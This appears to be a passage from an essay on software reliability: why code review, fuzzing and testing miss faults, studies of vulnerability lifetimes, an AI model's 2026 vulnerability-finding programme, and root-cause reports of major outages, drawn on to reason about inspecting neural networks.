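If one reader misses 40% of the faults, we might expect a second to miss 40% of those, leaving 16%. Readers do find different faults. On a later NASA project of about 40,000 lines, two developers read all of the code, and Basili reports that only 26% of the faults were found by both. He had expected more overlap, and took the low figure as a sign that they had not applied the reading technique properly.

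The overlap between two readers also gives a rough estimate of how many faults they both missed. Suppose each finds 63 faults and 26 of these are the same, which makes 100 different faults in total. The second reader found 26 of the first reader's 63, or 41%. If she found 41% of all the faults in the program, the program has about 153, and both readers missed about 53 of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

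This calculation assumes that the faults the first reader found were no easier for the second reader to find than the ones the first reader missed. Some faults are easier for everybody to find, so the number remaining is probably higher than 53.

Engineers sometimes make a similar assumption when they have separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification and run them side by side, hoping that the versions will rarely fail on the same input. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having programmers separately write many versions of one program and running them all on the same inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

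A two-version example shows how much this matters. Imagine that two programs watch over a chemical plant, that either can shut it down in an emergency, and that each fails on one demand in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a million:

**0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001**

Now suppose that 1% of emergencies are difficult, perhaps because several instruments give odd readings at once. Each program fails on 10% of the difficult emergencies and never on the others, so each one still fails on one demand in a thousand overall. But in a difficult emergency, both fail 1% of the time (10% × 10%), and the chance that both fail on a given demand is

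**0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001**

or one in ten thousand. The second program has made the plant ten times safer instead of a thousand times safer. The two teams need not have copied from each other or made the same mistake for this to happen. It is enough that some situations are harder than others for both.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) works through a similar case with three versions that vote on each output. Each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If failures are independent, the chance that the voting system fails during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

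Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for hardware, they argue, because engineers can put the parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies. Programming errors come from human reasoning, which nobody can isolate that way. A team also can't establish independence by testing its own versions. If the whole system must fail less than once in a billion hours, any two versions must also fail together less often than that, and confirming this would take as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system.

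Knight and Leveson studied a single program, so their result can't be used to estimate how strongly an aircraft manufacturer's own versions would be correlated. But it shows that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee independence, which a manufacturer relies on when it claims a thousandfold improvement. Separate versions can still be worth having, since they made the plant in the example ten times safer.

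The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. If five people were picked at random from a large group like the volunteers in Braz and colleagues' study, the chance that at least one would spot the SQL injection on first reading would be over 99%, and the chance for the negative number would be about 70%. Adding reviewers from a group doesn't help with a kind of fault that nobody in the group would recognise. Copies of one AI model are likely to share even more blind spots than a group of people, because they have the same weights.

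### Missing lines and distant assumptions

Some faults are hard to see because every line is correct but something is missing. Basili and Selby classed 10 of their 34 faults as such omissions. Structural testing did badly on these because a test that executes every line cannot execute a missing one, and 44% of the people who used it found no omissions. The negative-number vulnerability is also an omission. The program correctly multiplies the number of days by the price, so a reviewer has to notice that a check for negative numbers is missing.

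Other faults come from what one part of a program assumes about another. One of the four programs kept a database of references, each with a three-letter key, and used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input. If a record had that key, the program ignored it and every record after it. A reader could easily see the marker, but would recognise the fault only if she also knew that users were allowed to choose "ZZZ" as a key.

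Readers found more of these *interface faults* than testers did, which suggests that reading can catch faults that span several parts of a program. But the longest program in the experiment had 365 lines, so one person could read all of it in a session. Working reviewers usually see a small change to a much larger system. When researchers asked developers what made security review difficult, the developers mentioned outside libraries and interactions between separate pieces of code.

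Relevant information about a fault can be in another project's records, as a case in the data of Sridharkumar and colleagues shows. In February 2019 someone reported a problem in sockjs-node, a software library, and its maintainers fixed it in March 2020. Two months later, a developer opened a discussion in Meteor, a separate project that uses the library, because the problem could put a service out of action. Someone reading only the library's code would not have seen that discussion.

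The reading technique that did best at NASA ends by comparing what the code does with what the specification requires. An interpretability researcher who works out what part of a chatbot computes usually can't make that comparison, because there is no specification for that part.

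## Measurements of real code: how long faults stay hidden

Experiments test reviewers on fairly short programs whose faults are already listed. Programs in everyday use are much larger, and their developers often keep a dated record of every change. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read, researchers can use these records to find when a fault entered a program and when somebody removed it. The time in between is the fault's *lifetime*, the period in which anyone could have read the faulty code. Researchers can measure it only for faults that somebody eventually found.

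### Vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 projects, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic.

A vulnerability's repair is usually easier to date than its introduction. For 1,171 vulnerabilities, developers or other researchers had already identified the change that introduced the fault. For the rest, the team wrote a program to estimate the date. It found when the lines altered by each repair, or their neighbours, had last been changed, and averaged those dates. On the cases with known dates, this overestimated the mean lifetime by only 117 days, but individual estimates were often wrong by two years or more. The team therefore relied only on averages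 over at least 20 vulnerabilities.

The mean lifetime was just over four years, with large differences between projects:

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump (a network tool) | 8.7 | 8.9 |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. If the mean lifetime is *m*, the share of vulnerabilities that last longer than *t* is

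**e^(−t/m)**

If vulnerability lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, e⁻², or 13.5%, of vulnerabilities last more than eight years. The real share is close to this, at about 16%, interpolating between the fifth that lasted more than 7.0 years and the tenth that lasted more than 9.6.

If vulnerability lifetimes followed an exponential curve exactly, a vulnerability's age would not affect its chance of being found in the next year. With a mean lifetime of four years, people would find about 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, whether those were new or ten years old. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that the order of discovery within a project is more or less random. But their curve only describes vulnerabilities that people have found, so any that are extremely hard to find will not affect it until somebody finds them.

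The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers repaired rose by about 43 days per year. The team thought new vulnerabilities were more likely arriving at least as fast as old ones were being removed, because the age curve stayed exponential. If developers had been clearing out old vulnerabilities and adding few new ones, young vulnerabilities should have become a smaller part of the total, changing the curve's shape. The team did see a hopeful sign in the fact that vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code. In Chromium this gap was widening, perhaps because the oldest parts had few vulnerabilities left.

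The team also looked for an effect of *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing became common in open-source projects around 2016. The team expected fault lifetimes to rise at first, as fuzzers uncovered very old faults, and then to fall as fuzzers caught new ones quickly. Because fuzzing is well suited to finding memory faults, they compared these with other vulnerabilities in Linux from 2011 to 2020. The two groups followed the same trend, and neither showed the expected rise and fall.

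Fuzzing was still useful. One fuzzer had led developers to fix more than 3,000 Linux bugs. Most of these never entered the vulnerability database, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. A fuzzer could therefore prevent many vulnerabilities without shortening the recorded lifetimes of the others.

But fuzzing a program once does not find all its faults. A researcher who fuzzed the Linux code for USB devices reported one batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019. A separate team used a new technique to find more vulnerabilities in code that others had already fuzzed extensively. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known dates were USB faults that a fuzzer exposed after more than 13 years. Fuzzing makes rerunning a program very easy, but somebody still has to decide what kinds of input to generate.

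### The Linux kernel's repair records

Vulnerabilities are only a small share of software faults. When Linux developers repair a fault, they often add a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used these lines to collect 125,183 faults from the kernel's records since 2005. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. About one in seven faults lasted more than five years, and 4.2% more than ten.

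Most of these faults are not known to be vulnerabilities, though Qu often calls them that. Only 158 of her records include a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. The true number of vulnerabilities is surely higher, because a developer can repair one without mentioning its CVE number. But even the 1,473 Linux vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues matched to repairs would be only about 1% of her total.

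Those vulnerabilities lasted, on average, more than twice as long as the faults in Qu's data. One likely reason is that users complain about ordinary bugs, while a vulnerability may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it.

The fault lifetimes she measured are also more spread out than an exponential curve predicts. With a mean of 2.1 years, such a curve has a median of about 1.5 years and leaves fewer than 1% of faults undiscovered after ten years. The real median is half as long, and the share of faults that last beyond ten years is about five times as large. We would expect this from a mixture of easy faults, which people find within months, and hard ones, which stay for years. A fault that has lasted five years is probably one of the hard ones, so it is less likely than a new fault to be discovered in the next year.

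*Race conditions* were among the hardest faults to find and lasted 5.1 years on average. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities reaches a certain point first. Someone reading the code has to imagine every possible order of events, and a tester who repeats the same input may not get the same order again. Qu suggests that some races go wrong only about once in a million runs. She identified race conditions by keywords in the repair notes, a rough method. Her follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), reports that about 68,000 faults remained unclassified.

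A missing check caused one fault that lasted 19 years. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. In August 2006, a developer who was repairing a different fault changed network code so that it could raise the count twice but lower it only once. When that happened, the count never returned to zero and the kernel never freed the memory. The developer who repaired the fault in August 2025 could reproduce it by running a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes.

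### Whether people are finding faults faster

Qu also argues that kernel developers now find faults much sooner than they used to. She groups the faults by the year in which they entered the code:

| Introduced in | Mean lifetime (years) | Faults recorded | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 11,090 | 69% |

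She warns against trusting the mean lifetimes, because her data end in January 2026, when a fault from 2022 could not yet have lasted ten years. Statisticians call this problem *censoring*. She considers the last column a fairer measure and takes its rise as real progress.

Censoring affects the last column too, because each percentage is a share of the faults that people have found so far. About 7,650 of the faults from 2022 came to light within a year. If developers eventually find another 3,100 from that year, the share will drop from 69% to 54%, the same as for 2018. About 22% of the 2022 faults would then have taken more than three years to find. That may be on the high side, but it is possible in a dataset where one fault in seven took more than five years. (The figure for 2018 will probably fall as well, though by less.)

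The zero for 2010 probably arises because few developers were writing "Fixes:" lines at the time. Quick repairs would then be missing from the data, and only faults that survived until the practice spread could appear. Taken literally, the zero would mean that developers introduced more than a thousand faults that year and found none of them within twelve months. The number of recorded faults also rises elevenfold between 2010 and 2018, which is more likely to reflect wider use of the line than an equally large decline in code quality. Even over the whole period, only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix include the line.

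If this is right, the first two rows are very weak evidence of how quickly people found faults. The rise from 54% to 69% is more credible, but part of it is due to censoring. A better test would take only the faults found within three years of their introduction and measure the share found in the first year. Better tools may well have helped, as Qu believes, but we can't tell how much from her table.

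How researchers group faults also helps explain why lifetimes seem to fall here while Alexopoulos and colleagues found them rising. They grouped vulnerabilities by the year of repair, and the oldest possible fault gets older as a project ages. Qu grouped them by the year of introduction, so her most recent faults had the least time to grow old. Grouping by repair year therefore makes lifetimes appear to rise, and grouping by introduction year makes them appear to fall, even if people get no better or worse at finding faults.

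### Faults that almost never cause a failure

Some faults last because they rarely cause a failure. Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM products found faults that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. A single customer would almost certainly never see such a failure, but if 10,000 copies of the product were running, it would happen to someone about twice a year.

Removing these faults one by one is hard work for very little benefit. If a product had 100 faults of this kind and three others that each caused a failure every two years, removing all 100 rare faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Removing just one of the other three would prevent one every two years, 25 times as many.

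Repairs can also introduce new faults, as the 19-year-old fault in Linux shows. Suppose one repair in a hundred to the imaginary product adds a new fault that causes a failure every two years. The 100 repairs would then probably make the product less reliable. A company that counts only failures in ordinary use might sensibly leave the rare faults unrepaired.

This reasoning doesn't apply to vulnerabilities, because an attacker who knows about a rare fault can trigger it at will. People defending a program therefore have good reason to look for faults that its users would never encounter.

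### A sudden rise in search effort

How long faults stay hidden depends partly on how hard people look, and in 2026 people searched much harder. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described about a month of searching for faults with a new language model. The researchers' employer, the AI company Anthropic, had given the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

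The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where faults might be and ran the program to check, adding its own probes when needed. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain faults. The model could therefore read the source, rerun the program and instrument it, much as a human engineer can.

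Carlini and colleagues report that it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, many of them ten or twenty years old. They explained two of the old ones in detail after developers had fixed them.

**The fault in OpenBSD**, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. When computers exchange data over the internet, they number the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that have arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has also accepted acknowledgements of separate ranges, such as bytes 15 to 20 when bytes 11 to 14 are missing, and it keeps a list of the gaps.

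The code checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start, which was usually harmless. Elsewhere, it could crash if a single acknowledgement removed the only gap on the list and created a new one, because it would try to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted. This seemed impossible, since the range would have to start both no later than the gap and after the last byte acknowledged so far.

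But byte numbers have 32 binary digits and wrap round like the hours on a clock. To order two numbers, the code in effect took the shorter way round. On a clock face, this rule puts 3 after 12 and 8 after 3, but it also puts 8 before 12, because 8 is only four hours back from 12. Real byte numbers are always close enough together to avoid this problem. But because the code did not check the start of the range, an attacker could send a number that counted as both before the gap and after the last byte. As in Bloch's binary search, the arithmetic was right for the numbers programmers had in mind.

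**The FFmpeg fault** was 16 years old. A common video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg kept a table of which slice each small block of the picture belonged to. It first filled the table with the number 65,535, meaning "no slice yet". Real frames have a handful of slices, but the code did not limit how many a frame could have. If a frame had 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one was number 65,535. FFmpeg then treated an empty entry as part of that slice and wrote to memory it should not touch.

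The marker dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, though not a critical one. Like the "ZZZ" key in Basili and Selby's experiment, the marker was a value that meant "nothing here" but could also be real data. Testers had fuzzed FFmpeg with millions of generated videos, but a fuzzer that makes random changes to ordinary videos would hardly ever produce a frame with 65,536 slices.

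Before 2026, FFmpeg's faults had seemed fairly short-lived. If the three-year mean and the exponential curve had applied to all of its vulnerabilities, only about one in 200 would have lasted 16 years. The model also found several other vulnerabilities. The old fault shows how much these lifetimes may depend on the abilities of whoever was looking, though one case does not refute the curve.

The search was cheap by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old fault. The run that found that fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

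Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired, so Carlini and colleagues kept the details secret. They published digital fingerprints of some reports so readers could later confirm that the reports had existed at the time. They also said expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That figure does not measure how often the model raised a false alarm.

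False alarms were rare for memory faults because the researchers had a reliable automatic check. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it accesses memory it should not, so the model could confirm a suspected fault by causing such a crash. Many other kinds of fault have no automatic check like this.

### What happened to the reports

Anthropic has since published running totals. The May figures below come from its *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of its public dashboard posted by the security website Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

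| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The reviews in May covered only findings that the model had rated as high or critical in severity, so the two confirmation rates are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and faults that the maintainers (the people who look after a project, often as volunteers) do not intend to repair. Including these is reasonable when measuring how often the model was right, but it exaggerates the number of separate faults that needed attention.

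Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has been checking these claims since April. His first count, published by VulnCheck, found 40 CVE records that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. By September, Garrity (2026) could compare severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Developers had repaired 18 of the published faults before Anthropic reported them.

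*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports Garrity's November count of the entries in Anthropic's public ledger. There were 7,349, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. The ledger marked only 217 of the remaining 5,276 as fixed, or about 4%. The dashboard's total of 629 fixes is almost three times as high. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September and could not reconcile the figures.

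Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, examined the model's first five findings and found three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability. By November he had received 45 reports and analysed 34. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed vulnerabilities of low severity. These results are much worse than the dashboard's 94.2%. One possible reason is that Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers without outside review (3,225 of the 5,087 in the November total). A maintainer may also judge a real bug harmless because no attacker could reach it.

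Other projects are struggling with the number of reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), messages to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine a month to about 70. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that in spring 2026 the main problem changed from worthless AI-generated reports to too many good ones. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that different people were using the same AI tools and reporting the same faults. These duplicates are weak evidence that few faults remain, because the fish-counting logic assumes independent readers, and people who use the same model are hardly independent.

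Anthropic's critics also question how special Mythos Preview is. In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model raised false alarms. They added that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. In June, the blog's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* flatly denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and noted that developers had fixed almost none of the ones it found.

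The later figures partly address the complaint about false alarms, though they come from Anthropic. The small number of repairs is weak evidence that the faults were not real, because repairs depend on how much time maintainers have, and Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down. If Aisle is right, cheaper models could have found some of these old faults too. But reproducing a discovery can be much easier than making it, especially for someone who knows where to look.

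### Was a better reader all that was missing?

These discoveries support two different conclusions about access. For 27 years, anyone could read the OpenBSD code, run it and add probes to it, yet the fault survived, so access was not enough. But the model that found the fault needed no information that earlier readers lacked, so perhaps access was enough and finding the fault just took a better reader.

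The second conclusion explains why a fault could last for decades and then turn up in a search that cost less than $20,000. It gives interpretability researchers some reason for hope, since a network's weights may likewise contain information that nobody can yet extract. It also shows the value of access, because the model worked by reading the code and then running the program to test its guesses.

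But it gives up the claim that access and reruns are enough by themselves. If success also depends on the reader, someone who receives a clean report needs to know whether the reader was good enough, and can't learn that from the report. Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions presumably share most of their code, so the earlier search was far from complete.

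The case for the better reader would be much stronger if a considerably better model found almost nothing after developers had repaired everything that another model found. So far, the better model has found more faults. Even finding every memory fault would not make a program predictable, because programs fail in many other ways.

A network would also be harder to read this way, because its weights have no equivalent of the memory rule that AddressSanitizer enforces. Liu and Yang's tests on small networks suggest that today's models are much worse at reading weights than at reading code.

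### Most software works most of the time

All this evidence comes from things that went wrong. Nobody files a report when a program works, and vulnerability databases do not list the millions of lines that have never caused trouble. A person who learned about software only from these studies would think it less reliable than it is.

In Qu's data, about 9% of weekday changes to the Linux kernel introduced a fault that somebody later repaired and traced to the change with a "Fixes:" line. The true share is probably higher, since most repairs lack that line, but a large majority of changes may well have been fine. Attacks are also much rarer than vulnerabilities. Garrity gave his company's figures for the first half of 2026 in an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). The number of catalogued vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but the number that attackers used was not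 growing from year to year. A program can also contain a great many of Adams's rare faults and still hardly ever fail.

The objection is right that counting faults makes software look much less reliable than it is in ordinary use. But people also overlook faults that have not yet caused a failure, which makes programs look sounder than they are. Until 2026, OpenBSD's network code would have been a good example of software that simply worked.

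The objection also relies on evidence that doesn't come from reading code. We know that most software mostly works because people have used it for years and repaired what broke. That record covers ordinary use, but not attacks or new uses. People can build up the same kind of record for a neural network without looking at its weights.

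## Case reports: accidents and outages in inspectable systems

As far as anyone knows, the OpenBSD fault did no harm for 27 years. Other faults have destroyed a rocket and taken large parts of the internet offline. In the four cases below, engineers had the source code and could run it as often as they liked, both before and after the failure.

### A rocket with its predecessor's software

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry board's report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's movements. The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

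1. Before launch, a routine in this unit worked out which way the stationary rocket was facing. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late pause in the countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its developers left the software as it was.
2. The routine calculated a number that depended on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew much larger.
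3. The software converted the number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too big, and the conversion caused an error.
4. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error. The backup unit ran the same software and shut down first. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the sharp turn tore the rocket apart.

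Shutting down is a sensible response to a broken part because a healthy backup can take over, but it does not help when both units have the same design fault.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might not fit after conversion and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below its 80% target, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal number on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no explanation for the missing protection, so an outside reviewer would have struggled to question it.

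The supplier could have exposed the fault before launch by feeding the unit simulated signals from the predicted flight, but the specification did not call for this test. Engineers simulated many complete flights, but used software stand-ins for the two real units. They had planned to include the real ones but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully tested already and partly because the test electronics were not precise enough. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on earlier tests and on the unit's record on Ariane 4.

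Finding the cause was much easier. The European Space Agency's *Flight 501 failure first information*, issued while the agency was still setting up the board, already pointed to the electrical and software system. Investigators recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad and read their memories. They then ran the software with the actual flight trajectory and reproduced the failure.

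### A security update with one field too many

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where a crash brings down the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it released an update that made more than eight million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The update contained detection rules, which the program on each computer interprets, but no new program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. In July, one of the new rules required a specific value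 in that field. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

Anyone who compared the rule's definition, which had 21 fields, with the code, which supplied 20 values, could have noticed the mismatch. CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, but all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program checked the new rules before release and approved them because it also relied on the definition with 21 fields. These checks could therefore all miss the same fault. Releasing the rules to a few computers first would probably have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike did not do this.

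A record from a crashed computer identified CrowdStrike's driver and the exact instruction that tried to read the invalid address. That same day, CrowdStrike developed a check that compares the number of fields with the number of values, so its engineers must have found the mismatch quickly.

### A file that outgrew its limit

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, people trying to reach those sites began to see error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published an explanation the same day.

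The company uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file listing the model's features, the traits it bases its estimate on. The query retrieved the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying a database. This worked as long as only one database was visible to the query. That morning, engineers changed the permissions so that users could see a second one, which contained the underlying tables, and the query began to return duplicates.

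The software that handled web traffic had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded it. (Cloudflare says the number of rows "more than" doubled but does not explain how about 60 features became more than 200.) The newer version of the software detected that the file was too big and crashed, because its programmers had not written any other way to handle the error. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people.

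Cloudflare's engineers could have read the query and the limit at any time. But the people changing the permissions were trying to make database access safer and probably had no obvious reason to examine a query in the bot-detection system. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as carefully as it checks input from users.

The engineers had plenty of logs but at first misread them. The new permissions were reaching the database servers gradually, so some queries produced a good file and others a bad one. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. The debugging tools also slowed the network, because adding details to each error used a lot of processing power.

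Apparently nothing was wrong with the machine learning model itself, so a researcher who had studied its weights the day before would have found no sign of the coming outage.

### An old plan that replaced a new one

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Its DynamoDB database supports many of its other services, which find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One AWS program regularly writes a new plan for DynamoDB's directory entries, and three copies of another program, working separately, put the plans into effect. On the night of 19 October 2025 two of these copies interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

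1. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed copy then replaced the newer plan with its own. Its earlier check was out of date by this time.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all of DynamoDB's addresses in the region disappeared. None of the three copies could repair this, so people had to do it by hand.

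This was a race condition, a kind of fault that lasted about five years on average in Qu's Linux data. A careful reader of the code might have noticed that the program checked the plan's age only once, and asked what would happen if the next step, usually quick, took a very long time. AWS does not report whether anyone asked this. Rerunning the program would have given the usual result unless someone also reproduced the delay, though special tools can record and repeat the order of events.

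AWS restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but its customers' problems continued into the afternoon. Another AWS system keeps track of physical servers by holding a lease on each one, which it must renew every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue, and the system made no progress.

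AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the system had renewed all the leases, three hours after the original problem ended. Other backlogs then caused further problems.

### Failures that outlast their cause

A *metastable failure* continues after its trigger is gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) and called such failures much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, praised the paper but thought it exaggerated the idea's novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

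Retries are a common cause of outages. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users send 600. If a user's app gets no answer within two seconds, it resends the request, up to twice. The service works through its queue in order and does not detect when an app has stopped waiting.

Now half the servers restart, and capacity falls to 500 requests a second. The queue grows by 100 requests each second. After ten seconds it contains 1,000 requests, which take two seconds to process, so answers begin to arrive too late. The apps start retrying, and the 600 requests eventually become 1,800:

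| | Capacity | New requests | Including retries | Answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Half the servers restart | 500 | 600 | up to 1,800 | soon none |
| All servers are back | 1,000 | 600 | 1,800 | none |
| Operators admit only 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 900, then 300 | 300, once the queue clears |
| Operators admit everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

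In the third row, all the servers are healthy and user demand is normal, yet nobody gets an answer in time because the service is processing only requests that the apps have already abandoned. The operators have to turn users away until total requests, including retries, fall below 1,000. Restarting the servers to discard the queue saves time, as it did at AWS.

This is an emergent failure. Retrying works well for an occasional lost message, and answering requests in order is fair. An engineer who reviewed either program alone could reasonably approve it.

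Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) and identified 21 metastable failures, though some are less certain because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable.

They also derived a level of demand at which a service always recovers on its own:

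**safe demand = normal capacity / largest possible amplification**

Two retries can triple the number of requests, so the service in the example is safe below about 333 new requests a second. At 600 it works well until something overloads it for long enough. If the apps can retry without limit, there is no safe level. Companies often accept the risk because spare capacity is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) that answers 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

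The formula suggests that engineers can predict at least some emergent failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a model that predicts when a small but realistic service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simpler model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. Both approaches need more than source code, which doesn't show how many requests users will send or how long a server will take to answer under strain. Someone also has to apply the method to the right system. The AWS outage came five months after Isaacs and colleagues presented their paper, which Amazon hosts on its research website.

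### Simple tests that nobody ran

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence that large outages can be foreseen, even when they look like freak events. It covers 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. All five systems were designed to keep working when individual parts failed.

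*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* reports that almost all of the failures could be reproduced on three or fewer machines, although companies often run these systems on hundreds. The logs usually contained enough information to reproduce the failures. But testers would still have had trouble finding most of them in advance, because the failures tended to require an unusual series of events, with particular inputs in a particular order.

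The worst failures, which affected most or all users, were easier to prevent. In 92% of them, the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed more than half of the worst failures. A tester can force an error to happen and watch the response, without guessing which series of events might cause the error.

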